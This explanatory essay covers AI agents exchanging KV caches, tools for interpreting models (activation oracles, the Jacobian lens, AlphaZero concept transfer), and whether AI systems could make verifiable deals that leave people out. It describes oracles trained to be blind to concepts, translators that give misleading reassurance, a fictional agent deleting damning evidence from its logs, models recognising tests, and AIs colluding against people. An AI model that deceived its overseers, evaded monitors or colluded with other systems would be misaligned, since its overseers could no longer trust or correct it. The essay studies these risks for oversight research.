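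The speed gains are easier to believe because the sender skips a slow step, but the messages are much larger than text. The cache in Llama-3 8B holds 65,536 numbers for each token, or about 130 kilobytes at the usual precision. A 100-token message is therefore about 13 megabytes, compared with some 400 characters of text. That size hardly matters inside a data centre, but the message would take about a second to send over an ordinary office connection. Compression can help, and *KVMARK* mentions a method that keeps only 10% to 20% of the positions.

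### What a person could read of a cache

A manager who opened the 13-megabyte message would find about 6.5 million numbers that she couldn't read directly. She could learn something about the message indirectly, in three ways.

A's system could log the text that the cache came from. In the simplest setup, the cache is the model's processed version of the documents and notes in the context of A's agent, so the log would show her most of what went into the cache. This wouldn't work if the agent had also reasoned in numbers.

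She could also have a model turn the cache back into words. *Draft-KV* first trains the system to reconstruct text from the messages, then to use them for a task. If the reconstruction is good, she knows that the cache contains at least that text, but not whether it contains anything else. Using AI systems to read internal states also has wider problems.

Finally, A's agent could send words alongside the numbers. *Beyond tokens* lists one such setup, from Brito and Baquero's *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), in which a full cache accompanies visible text. The manager would then have to trust that the text matches the cache, since B's agent might act on the cache and ignore the text.

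Latent communication doesn't solve B's problem of trust either. A cache gives B's agent much more of what A's agent was processing than a sentence would, but A could have had its agent read a false stock report first. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark that breaks if anybody alters a cache in transit, which protects both firms from a third party but doesn't protect B from A.

### Words or numbers

The main reason for agents to exchange numbers instead of text is speed, which matters more as the number of agents grows. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) argues that text also makes communication less accurate, because models don't represent information internally in anything like sentences. Each conversion to words and back loses something, and over a long conversation the losses can build up until the agents misunderstand their roles or abandon the plan. That is plausible,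 but Wenzel's result suggests that the loss may not matter much on the tasks researchers have tried so far.

The reasons for AI systems to communicate in words are strongest between firms. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* describes text as the only representation shared by every model, which is a result of training them all on human writing. Words also protect private information better. A2A's opacity is meant to let A's agent say "80 pallets" without revealing the forecast behind the offer, which a full cache might reveal.

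Messages in words also make it easier to debug errors and settle disputes. If B's lorry arrives on Friday and there are 60 pallets, the staff can look up whether A's agent wrote 60 or 80. With a cache, they would have to work out whether A's agent sent the wrong figure or B's agent misread the right one. An auditor might need the exact version of the model that wrote the cache, and the developer may have withdrawn that version by the time the case comes up.

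For now, communication through numerical states seems most likely to spread among copies of one model inside one company. Those agents have the same owner, so they rarely need to make deals with each other. Agents with different owners do need to make deals, and they have better reasons to keep using words.

Two firms that rent the same model from the same provider are the exception, because their agents could exchange caches without a translator. The firms or a regulator could require a written version of every message, but the model would then have to write the text, which would remove most of the speed gain. Storing the caches and turning one into words only on request would take less computation, but the overseer would then be relying on an AI system's translation.

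## Using AI systems to explain other AI systems to people

When A's staff can't read what passes between the agents, or can't follow their own agent's reasoning, they could ask another AI system to explain it. Researchers already use AI systems to describe what goes on inside models, and they have measured how often some of these descriptions are right.

### Asking questions about a model's activations

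A language model's activations are the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. An activation oracle is a second language model that takes these numbers and a question in English, and answers in English. A manager could run A's agent on one of B's requests, copy the activations, and ask the oracle whether the agent plans to deliver.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs in three steps:

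1. They copied the model they wanted to study.
2. They gave the copy prompts with placeholders in them. At each placeholder they added activations from the original model to the copy's own, scaled to a similar size.
3. They trained the copy on about a million examples with known answers. Some asked about the original model's instructions, such as what tone it had to use. Others asked yes-or-no questions about a text, or had the copy guess up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.

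This took only 10 hours on one graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers then tested the oracles on models whose own training had given them something to hide. In one test, each of 20 models hinted at a secret word, such as "moon", but never stated it. In another, a model followed coded instructions without disclosing them. A third used models that had learned invented facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle saw only the activations from a sentence containing a person's name.

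| What the oracle had to find | Success rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word | 21% | 4% for the best other tool that looks inside the model |
| A coded instruction | 59% | 52% for the best other tool that looks inside the model |
| A fact about a fictional person | About 14% | About 5% for an untrained copy |

The oracles did better than the earlier tools, but they still got the secret word wrong about four times in five. On open questions about the fictional people, an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, while the models themselves answered over 80% correctly, although the activations given to the oracle may not have contained all that knowledge. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, having the model complete a sentence that began "The secret is" worked better than the oracle, without looking inside the model.

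An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose B's request says that the order is urgent, and the oracle reports that A's agent is treating it as urgent. The oracle might have read this from the agent's assessment of the request, or it might have reconstructed the words of the request from the activations and guessed, as anyone who read the request could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. The fictional people were a test for it, because an oracle couldn't guess a person's favourite food from the name alone.

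Oracles rarely signal when they are guessing. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train theirs to express uncertainty, and found that they often guessed without saying so. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that when publicly released oracles were tested on safety tasks, about half of their free-text answers were too generic to check, and their stated confidence barely predicted whether their answers were correct.

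Newer designs give the oracle more information. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), for example, uses an oracle that receives activations from every layer instead of just one. The extra information doesn't show how the oracle reached its answer. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up an account of the mechanism to get a question-and-answer tool.

### Describing the parts of a model

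Other researchers have had AI systems write a label for each part of a network. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model:

1. GPT-4 saw short texts, with a number for each word showing how strongly the neuron had responded to it, and wrote a description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then saw only the description and some text, and guessed how strongly the neuron would respond to each word.
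3. The researchers scored the description by how closely the guesses followed the real responses. A perfect match scored 1, and guesses unrelated to the responses scored 0.

Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, got a description that scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. Jing Huang and colleagues later checked the descriptions that had looked most reliable and found high error rates and little evidence that the neurons influenced the model's behaviour in the way the descriptions implied.

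The scores are low partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers now mostly label the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. Those labels have the weakness that Ladner and Althoff demonstrated, because rewording a sentence can change which features are active.

The scoring method also measures legibility to a machine. The same model wrote the description and tested it, so wording that meant little to a person could still have scored well.

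### Words that a model is ready to produce

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that doesn't need a second model. The lens takes the activations at one layer and one position in a text and returns a ranked list of words that those activations generally make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later on.

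To build the lens, the researchers measured how a small change in each activation affects the model's later output, and averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts. Suppose a layer had only two activations. On average, raising the first by 1 adds 2 to the score of the word "refuse" and 0.5 to the score of "lend". Raising the second by 1 subtracts 1 from "refuse" and adds 1 to "lend". If A's agent has activations of 3 and 1, "refuse" scores 3 × 2 − 1 = 5 and "lend" scores 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. The lens would rank "refuse" first, even if the agent was writing about the weather.

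The researchers tested whether these words affect the model's behaviour or merely accompany it. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, and "soccer" ranked highly in the lens just before the model answered. When they swapped the part of the activations that represented "soccer" with the part that represented "rugby", the model answered "rugby". Across 14 categories, such as animals and countries, the swap put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

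They then split the model's full representation of a concept into the part that the lens can express, typically 6% to 7%, and the rest. Swapping only the first part worked in 59% of trials, while swapping only the rest worked in 5%. So a small share of what the model computes seems to determine what it can report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this share to the part of brain activity that people have conscious access to.

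The lens has revealed things that a model's text did not. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed the words "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers suppressed such words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it hadn't before.

The lens misses a lot, however. The part of the activations that it can express never accounts for more than 10% of their variation. It can name only concepts with one-token names, and its output from roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. A model can also use information that never appears in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a passage set in the past and asked for the next word, it correctly used the past tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place.

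Similarly, A's agent might habitually refuse requests on Mondays without "Monday" ever appearing in the lens's output. A word that does appear could give the staff reason to worry, but a word's absence should reassure them very little.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

All of these methods describe a model using words that people already have, but an AI system might rely on concepts that have no word. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find such concepts in AlphaZero and teach them to people. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person.

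When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many continuations and settles on one. The researchers compared its activations along the chosen continuation with those along worse ones. They looked for a set of weights, with as many zeros as possible, that gave the chosen continuation a higher weighted sum of activations at every step. Each set they found was a candidate concept.

They first filtered the candidates by using each concept to teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which studied example positions and then faced new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's own games didn't account for those concepts better than grandmasters' games did, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

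Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part. Each solved a set of puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
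| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Of the 13 concepts in the study, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were learning. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which invited its opponent to push a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn push exposed the opposing king enough for White to give up its queen later and still come out ahead. Grandmasters know each of these ideas separately. In another puzzle for the same concept, one grandmaster described the combination of ideas as useful but "not natural".

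This is evidence that people can learn some of what a machine has worked out for itself, but it is limited. The weaker AlphaZero had a control condition, in which it studied random positions from strong games, but the grandmasters did not. They may have improved partly because AlphaZero's solutions encouraged them to look for stranger moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and call the study a proof of concept.

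The study also leaves out most of what an overseer would want. The method produces no written description of a concept, and the researchers found the concepts hard to label. The grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, but that doesn't show they could explain them. They also rank in the top 0.004% of rated players, and few warehouse managers have studied pallet loans for as long as the grandmasters have studied chess. The researchers had already discarded every concept they couldn't teach to the weaker program, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people couldn't learn.

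### Whether different models represent things alike

Translation would be easier if AI systems tended to arrive at similar concepts, and easier still if those concepts resembled human ones. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI systems are converging on similar representations, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that models learn from data produced by the same world, and that the more tasks a model has to perform well, the fewer representations of that world will work for all of them. Larger and better models should therefore develop more similar representations.

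One way to test whether two models represent sentences similarly is to give both the same 1,000 sentences and find the ten that each represents as closest to a given sentence. If six of the ten are the same for both, the overlap is 60%, compared with about 1% by chance. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" and extends the claim to the human brain, but adds that researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging to.

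Part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Comparing two 50-layer models this way gives 2,500 pairs, so larger models have more chances to match by luck. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for such effects. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models were still more alike in which items they represent as neighbours, but the trend in measures of overall similarity largely disappeared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that the correction itself can remove a real trend, and treats overall convergence as an open question.

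*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is less encouraging about using one model to explain another. It compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that training made them less alike. On a scale where 1 means the same overall structure, untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612, so much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design. The remaining similarity was mostly in the layers that process the input, not in those where the model arrives at its answer. If this holds for the warehouses' agents, B's agent might be a good guide to how A's agent reads a request but a poor guide to why it refuses.

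Attempts to translate directly between models also suggest that they share some structure. In model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small connecting layer. If the combined network still works, the two represent things in compatible ways. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), the raw numbers may differ between models while the distances between items stay consistent, so a fairly simple conversion can be enough. The cache translators that let different models work together also rely on some common structure. But a translator can let another model perform a task without capturing anything a person would recognise as a reason.

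It is harder to show that a model's concepts resemble human ones. Language models learn from human writing, so we should expect them to have some human concepts. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned chess without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still predict many human chess concepts accurately from its activations. This suggests that the problem itself leads different learners to some of the same ideas. It doesn't show that AlphaZero uses those ideas as people do, because this kind of method can find information that a network contains but doesn't use. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar objection to the whole hypothesis, and argues for studying what a representation does in the system, not just what it correlates with.

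### Why a translator might mislead

An overseer who relies on an AI translator no longer has to understand the original system directly, but has to decide whether to trust the translator. The oracles' wrong guesses are the simplest kind of failure. A fluent wrong answer is probably worse than none, because A's staff may stop looking for the right one.

An AI system that explains another can say something true but leave out what matters. Karvonen and colleagues gave oracles the difference in activations between an ordinary model and a copy trained to give, for example, risky financial advice. On average, the oracles' answers were good enough to identify the subject, finance, but not to suggest that anything was wrong with the model. They add that better answers may not have been possible, since most of the retrained models behaved normally on other subjects. Still, a manager told that her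 agent was "focused on stock lending" would not learn that it gave risky advice.

The AI system giving the explanation might also have a stake in the answer. Suppose A's staff ask B's agent to explain what A's agent is doing. B's agent may be well placed to do this, because it has already checked A's program for the deal. But B gets 2 if the deal goes ahead and 0 if A's staff cancel it. If an accurate account would make them cancel, B gains if its agent gives a reassuring one instead. A's agent has the same incentive when it describes itself, if it aims only to maximize A's payoff in the game.

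Using a copy of A's agent as the translator may not avoid this, since the copy may have the original's aims as well as its abilities. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on the model from before it acquired its secret, so the oracles hadn't learned to keep it. Staff at A could likewise archive an early version of their agent and use it as the translator. This wouldn't help if the early version already had the unwanted aim.

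Somebody could also tamper with the AI system that does the explaining. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles that further training has made blind to particular concepts. Its central point is that an oracle can fail to report a concept that is present in the activations. A supplier who wanted to hide price-fixing could in principle sell an oracle that is blind to it but answers everything else well.

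The Jacobian lens is a fixed calculation based on a model's weights, so it has no interests of its own, but training the model can change what the lens shows. Anthropic's researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work and asked for them. In tests without interruptions, words such as "honestly" and "ethical" became more prominent in the lens, and the model's dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing those words raised the score to 0.22, so here they reflected a real improvement. A developer might still be able to train a model so that the lens shows reassuring words without the model becoming more honest.

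### Checking the translator

Staff could ask several translators and compare the answers. If three translators each miss a hidden clause 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if one clause in ten involves something that no translator can detect, perhaps because they all learned from similar data, all three miss about 10% of the clauses, and a fourth would hardly help. If models converge, translators will be easier to build but more likely to share blind spots.

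Asking the same oracle repeatedly is less useful than asking different ones, though *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* mentions work that reduced false answers by keeping only answers that enough samples agreed on. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then asking again with the options reversed, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last. These checks catch random errors and simple biases, but not an error that the oracle makes every time.

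A more independent translator may also be less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that a model explains its own computations better than a different model does. A translator from an unrelated developer, which A's staff have most reason to trust, may therefore understand A's agent least.

The staff can measure the translator's accuracy by planting facts. They could train 30 copies of A's agent, each to follow a different secret rule, and ask the translator to find each rule. They should also include some copies with no secret rule, to see how often the translator invents one. Finding all 30 rules would be good evidence but not conclusive, since a translator that misses one rule in ten on average would still find all 30 about 4% of the time.

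A secret added by brief training may also be unusually easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by mixing a large amount of ordinary conversation into the training, but they acknowledge that real development changes a model in far more ways than their tests did. A deceptive translator could also report the planted rules and omit the real ones, if it could tell them apart.

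The staff can also ask the translator for predictions. If it claims that A's agent refuses requests on Mondays, they can send the agent the same request on a Monday and a Tuesday. This is a better test than asking whether the explanation sounds right or checking that the translator and the agent reach the same answer. Kim and Lee's translator matched the solver's answer almost every time without having to follow the solver's reasoning.

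The translator's predictions have to be about cases that are hard to guess. If A's agent grants 95 requests in 100, a translator that always predicts "yes" will be right 95% of the time without any information about how the agent decides. The useful tests are the five refusals and any other cases where the translator's prediction differs from what an experienced manager would have expected. A compact proof could cover every input for a very small network, but the staff can test A's agent only in situations that they think of and can safely stage.

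The managers could also test themselves, as Schut and colleagues tested the grandmasters. They would predict the agent's decisions on one set of requests, read the translator's explanation, and then predict its decisions on new requests. Some of the managers should get a plausible but false explanation instead, because any explanation might make people pay closer attention. If this group improves as much as the others, nobody has learned how the agent works from the real explanation.

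## What verifiable deals between AIs would mean for human oversight

Testing a translator helps A's staff only if they can still act on what they learn. Some researchers expect people to lose that ability, because AI systems may come to make binding deals with each other that people can neither join nor check. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems have a lot to gain from binding deals with each other.
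2. A deal binds only if each party can verify that the others will keep it.
3. Capable AI systems will find ways to verify each other, and people needn't be able to follow them.
4. AI systems will therefore make deals among themselves and leave people out.

Verifiable deals between AIs seem to offer real gains, and people could share in them. Leskelä points out that, in standard theories of international relations, wars are hard to avoid forever mainly because nations have no reliable way to commit to peace. AI systems that could commit might avoid arms races that would otherwise harm everybody. But they might also make deals at the expense of people who have no part in them.

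### Why people might be left out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the best-known version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect that AI much more capable than people would kill everyone. In item 34, he argues that people can't take part in coordination schemes between superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than any person, partly because people can't reason reliably about such systems' code. He would expect 20 superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

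Item 35 is about the safety strategy of having one AI check another. Suppose that one AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second AI checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. It seems that the checker would expose a dangerous design, since it gains nothing from staples. Yudkowsky describes two ways in which this could fail:

- The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its design through. It doesn't have to know what the checker wants, but the checker has to be able to verify the commitment, which he thinks a human-level intelligence couldn't do.
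- The designer could hide the code for a new superintelligence inside the design. The new system would divide the universe between the two of them. A superhuman checker would see this in the design, and people would not.

People might still hope that AI systems would leave them alone. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that people could live safely among far more capable robots, as retired people do in a country with good laws, if the robots used the same law among themselves as they used with people. Dai replied in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge into one agent would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours, just as people who see a farmer take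 eggs from his hens don't conclude that he is a thief who will rob them next.

AI systems might also hold back from taking people's resources because they are afraid of each other. Suppose people have resources worth 30 and three AI systems have 20 each. If the three took everything from people and split it equally, each would have 30. But each would then have to worry that the other two might turn on it, as the leaders of the French Revolution turned on one another. If each expects to lose more than 10 on average to such betrayals, they do better to leave people alone. This reason for restraint disappears if the three can rewrite their own code and prove to each other that none will ever betray the rest.

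For this reason, some people think the worst case would be a world in which AI systems can interpret each other but people can't interpret them. In the example, people lose everything because the systems can trust each other. The same kind of proof could also bind the three systems never to take anything from people, but they would need a reason to want that.

### Whether AI systems could read each other

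Joey Marcellino objects on the forum LessWrong that the "source code" of a superintelligence will probably be a neural network, and that proving things about it may take an impractical amount of computation. Work on compact proofs supports this objection, since the researchers had to stick to tiny networks or single layers. Other sceptics compare the idea to people cooperating by looking at each other's brain scans.

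One reader guessed, in reply to Marcellino, that the most advanced systems would eventually stop being neural networks of this kind. That fits Leskelä's forecast that AI systems may eventually redesign themselves to be more compact and readable, perhaps in ways that human researchers couldn't find. Until then, they would be bad at committing to anything, even if they were superhuman in other ways. Leskelä adds that a compact design isn't necessarily readable, because there may be many ways to build it and no clearly most efficient one.

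If this forecast is right, people aren't at such a disadvantage at first. Leskelä even suggests that people could be better at showing they are honest than separately trained AI systems, because people share an evolutionary history that adapted them to living in groups. A's manager might be a better judge of B's manager than A's agent is of B's agent.

Another obstacle is that an agent may be able to hide its intentions from another if it is much more capable or knows something the other doesn't. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a fictional example. The US president orders two companies' leading models to test each other for dangerous goals. One of them, Agent-4, has such goals, and the other, Elara-3, becomes increasingly confident of it. But Agent-4 is more capable. It has already removed the most damning evidence from its logs,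 and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's records. Human scientists find the results ambiguous.

A made-up story isn't evidence of what will happen, but the problem it describes is plausible. If it is real, deals may be easier between systems of similar ability, and people would struggle to inspect a system far more capable than they are.

Leskelä describes two ways around differences in ability, one of which is to use an intermediary. If A's agent and C's agent can't read each other but both can read B's agent, perhaps because it shares some parts with one and a long history with the other, A and C could verify their agreements through B. In principle, a person could take A's place and use B's agent to verify agreements with a system that no person could judge directly, but she would first have to establish that she could trust B's agent.

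Alternatively, several parties could build an arbitrator, a system with far more computing power than any of them, whose only job is to judge whether each will keep its commitments. If the parties are similarly capable and build it together, none of them can easily bias it in secret. The main drawback is that keeping the arbitrator well ahead of the systems it judges would take a lot of resources, perhaps more than the resulting deals are worth.

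### Cooperation without verification

AI systems may not need to verify each other to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues mention the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, some of which ended their own runs to get information for others. Nobody has reported that these agents proved anything about one another. They were the same or similar models, so each may have had good reason to expect the others to act as it did.

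The Agent-4 scenario describes another method. Agent-4 wants to cooperate with a Chinese model, but neither trusts the other. They form a single organisation of hundreds of thousands of copies of both models and spread the copies throughout the Chinese company's work, so that each side depends on the other. This lets the models cooperate without being able to read each other's intentions. Firms do something similar when they take shares in each other.

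So the second step of the argument is too strong, which weakens the hope that opaque AI systems couldn't gang up on people. They may not need to cooperate, either. European powers conquered much of the world while fighting wars against each other.

### What a proof could do for people who can't follow it

Yudkowsky is probably right that people couldn't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. But if a superintelligence could prove to another that it would keep a promise, people with a readable specification and a copy of the proof could check the proof too, as A's staff could with the stock deal.

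Yudkowsky imagines showing somebody in the thirteenth century the correct design of an air conditioner. They wouldn't understand from the design why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physical laws that nobody then knew. They would understand the claim "this makes the room colder", and a trustworthy proof of it would be useful to them, but they wouldn't know to ask whether the machine leaks a harmful gas.

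This gap matters more for larger tasks. In items 28 to 30, Yudkowsky argues that people can't check the plans of a far more capable AI, because the plans take effect through a world that nobody fully understands. A proof that a program releases pallets on request is about the program, and its specification is fairly short. Proving that a new technology is safe for humanity would require a specification covering everything people care about and everything the technology might affect, and nobody knows how to write one.

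The third step of the argument therefore seems right about understanding but only partly right about verifying. Tools that AI systems develop to read each other might also help people, just as the chess grandmasters learned a little from AlphaZero. But AI systems would have to share the tools, and those that benefit from being unreadable to people have a reason not to.

### Deals that harm people who can read them

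People can lose out even when they understand a deal perfectly. Economists have studied this with pricing algorithms, where the outsiders are customers.

Salcedo (2016), in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, gives an example with two firms that sell the same thing for two days. Suppose that they are A and B, and that they now rent out storage space. Their daily profits are as follows, with A's first:

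| | B charges a high price | B charges a low price |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges a high price** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A charges a low price** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, so without algorithms both firms charge the low price and earn 2 over the two days. Now suppose A uses an algorithm that charges the low price on the first day and copies B's first-day price on the second. B can read the algorithm, but there is a small probability, µ, that A will replace it overnight.

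- If B charges the low price on the first day, it earns 1. On the second day it earns 1 if A's algorithm is still in place, and at most 3 if A has replaced it. The total is at most 2 + 2µ on average.
- If B charges the high price on the first day, it earns nothing. On the second day A's algorithm charges the high price, so B undercuts it and earns 3. If A has replaced the algorithm, B can still earn at least 1. The total is at least 3 − 2µ on average.

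If µ is 0.1, B expects at most 2.2 from starting low and at least 2.8 from starting high. B starts high whenever µ is below 1/4. A benefits too. It earns 3 on the first day, and it would have earned 2 in total if B had charged the low price throughout. The firms never spoke to each other. B raised its price because it could read what A would do in response.

In Salcedo's full model, customers keep arriving and each firm can occasionally revise its algorithm. If firm A adopts an algorithm that charges a high price until firm B undercuts it and then punishes B with low prices, B's best reply when it next revises its algorithm is to match A's high price for a long run of customers. If customers arrive often and revisions are rare, the firms' joint profits are close to monopoly profits in every equilibrium.

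Salcedo concludes in the abstract of a 2016 talk that pricing algorithms "inevitably lead to" collusion. This is a stronger result than those for programs like DUPOC. When programs can read each other, mutual cheating always remains an equilibrium, so cooperation is possible but not certain. But Salcedo's model has only two identical firms, and a third that undercut them might end the collusion.

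A customer could read both algorithms, since each would fit in a sentence. She would know why storage is expensive but would still have to pay the high price. If she could read both algorithms but neither firm could read the other's, the price would probably be lower.

Firms can reach high prices without reading each other's algorithms. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers let two copies of a simple learning algorithm set prices in a simulated market. Each learned by trial and error to answer a price cut with a much larger one, and the threat of a price war kept prices high. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist who has studied possible remedies, told the magazine that "it's hard to figure out what to rule out".

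The law has the same difficulty. Companies may legally keep prices high by watching and matching each other, as long as they don't make an agreement. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, explains that courts tolerate this because any rule against it would also deter useful behaviour, and because similar prices may just reflect similar costs. Sethi argues that these reasons don't apply to algorithms, partly because an investigator can test how an algorithm responds to a thousand hypothetical price cuts, which is impossible with a sales manager.

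### Choosing what agents know about each other

If mutual transparency can hurt outsiders, an overseer might want to limit it. Duclaux and colleagues propose treating what agents know about each other as a design choice. They focus mainly on safety methods that rely on one AI exposing another's faults, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other.

Suppose A's managers have two agents audit each other's work, with the same payoffs as in the stock-lending game. Staying silent about the other's faults corresponds to lending, and reporting them corresponds to cheating. The managers now want the agents to "cheat" by reporting each other. Agents that can verify each other's silence may both stay silent. Undetectable look-alikes would undermine that silence, just as they would undermine the stock deal.

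Regulators have considered similar limits on what pricing algorithms can know. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* lists several proposals. Joseph Harrington suggested banning algorithms that receive information they could use to collude, such as their rivals' actions. Emilio Calvano and colleagues want computer scientists to make the algorithms easier to interpret. Given Salcedo's result, it matters who can interpret them. Requiring A and B to publish their algorithms might make it easier for them to collude, but requiring them to show the algorithms only to a regulator wouldn't.

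Limiting information is a difficult way to prevent collusion, because colluders don't need all of it. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, study an intermediary that knows the state of the market and decides what to tell competing firms in order to raise their joint profits. The intermediary does best by hiding some of what it knows, which at times pushes prices above what a monopolist would charge. So a regulator who sees firms sharing less information can't conclude that they are competing more.

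Duclaux and colleagues found more cooperation with greater transparency in their experiments, but they leave open whether this holds in general and don't claim to know how much to reveal. A designer also can't easily hide an agent from its own copy, since the copy can guess what the agent will do from what it would do itself in the same position. A's agent has to be visible to B for the stock loans but hidden from its fellow auditor, so A's managers could use a different agent for each job and give the two no way to communicate.

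Those who fear that only AI systems will be able to interpret AI systems have suggested a more drastic limit. If people can't learn to interpret them, perhaps developers should make them exceptionally hard to interpret, even for other AI systems. Opaque systems would have trouble forming a coalition against people. They might also stop anyone from building readable systems, which could coordinate better and would threaten them.

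Keeping AI systems opaque would be a desperate measure. It would give up on people reading the systems, and on any warnings that might provide. It would also rule out many useful deals, such as agreements to avoid an arms race and promises that an AI might make to people. Developers would have to keep to it even though a readable system could win more business. If Leskelä's forecast is right, the systems themselves would have a reason to undo it. Opacity also does nothing about AI systems that cooperate because they are copies of each other.

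### Successors that rivals build together

Rival AI systems could avoid having to read each other by jointly building a new system and handing everything over to it, as Dai suggested in 2008. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, shows how this might look to the people involved.

In the darker ending of AI 2027, the United States and China each depend on a superintelligence and are close to war. The AIs propose a peace deal in which a single successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. It is supposed to pursue the flourishing of both countries and everyone else. The two AIs design it and its hardware together, and each country replaces its chips under international monitoring. But both AIs have secret goals, and Consensus-1 actually pursues a compromise between those goals. It is helpful for months and then kills almost everyone.

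The replacement plan is clever because, as AI Futures Project explains, neither country has to trust the other to finish the job. If one side breaks the agreement when 30% of the chips have been replaced, it has to fight all of its rival's systems and the 30% of its own that already run Consensus-1, which is bound by the treaty. Hiding a data centre is also risky, because a country's own new systems would search for it.

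All of this protects the two countries from each other, and the two AIs from each other. Inspectors could use attestation to confirm that every chip runs Consensus-1, but that wouldn't show what Consensus-1 is trying to do. For that, people in the story rely on the AIs that designed it. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* argues more generally that people probably couldn't design a trustworthy mind themselves, or tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them.

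In the other ending of AI Futures Project's scenario, the American company slows down and builds a model whose reasoning people can read. This model speeds up AI research 20 times, compared with 70 times for the old one. The company uses it to develop a better model, Safer-2, and then builds Safer-3, which people can't read but Safer-2 can. Each model oversees the next. The American AI, which serves its overseers, then makes a deal with China's AI, which has secret goals of its own. The Chinese system gets some resources in distant space in return for its cooperation.

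In this version, people have a representative they can trust, so they don't have to negotiate themselves. This seems the best reply to Yudkowsky's claim that people can't join such deals. But it depends on the chain of overseers. If each link had a 95% chance of preserving what people wanted, and the links failed independently, a chain of ten would have about a 60% chance. If the first model had a secret goal, it could pass that goal to all the others. Yudkowsky would also expect people to fail at the first link, since he thinks nobody knows how to make a superintelligence share human goals.

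### What people would need to take part

People could take part in a deal between AI systems, directly or through a representative, if they had their own checker, a say in the specification, and the power to refuse the deal.

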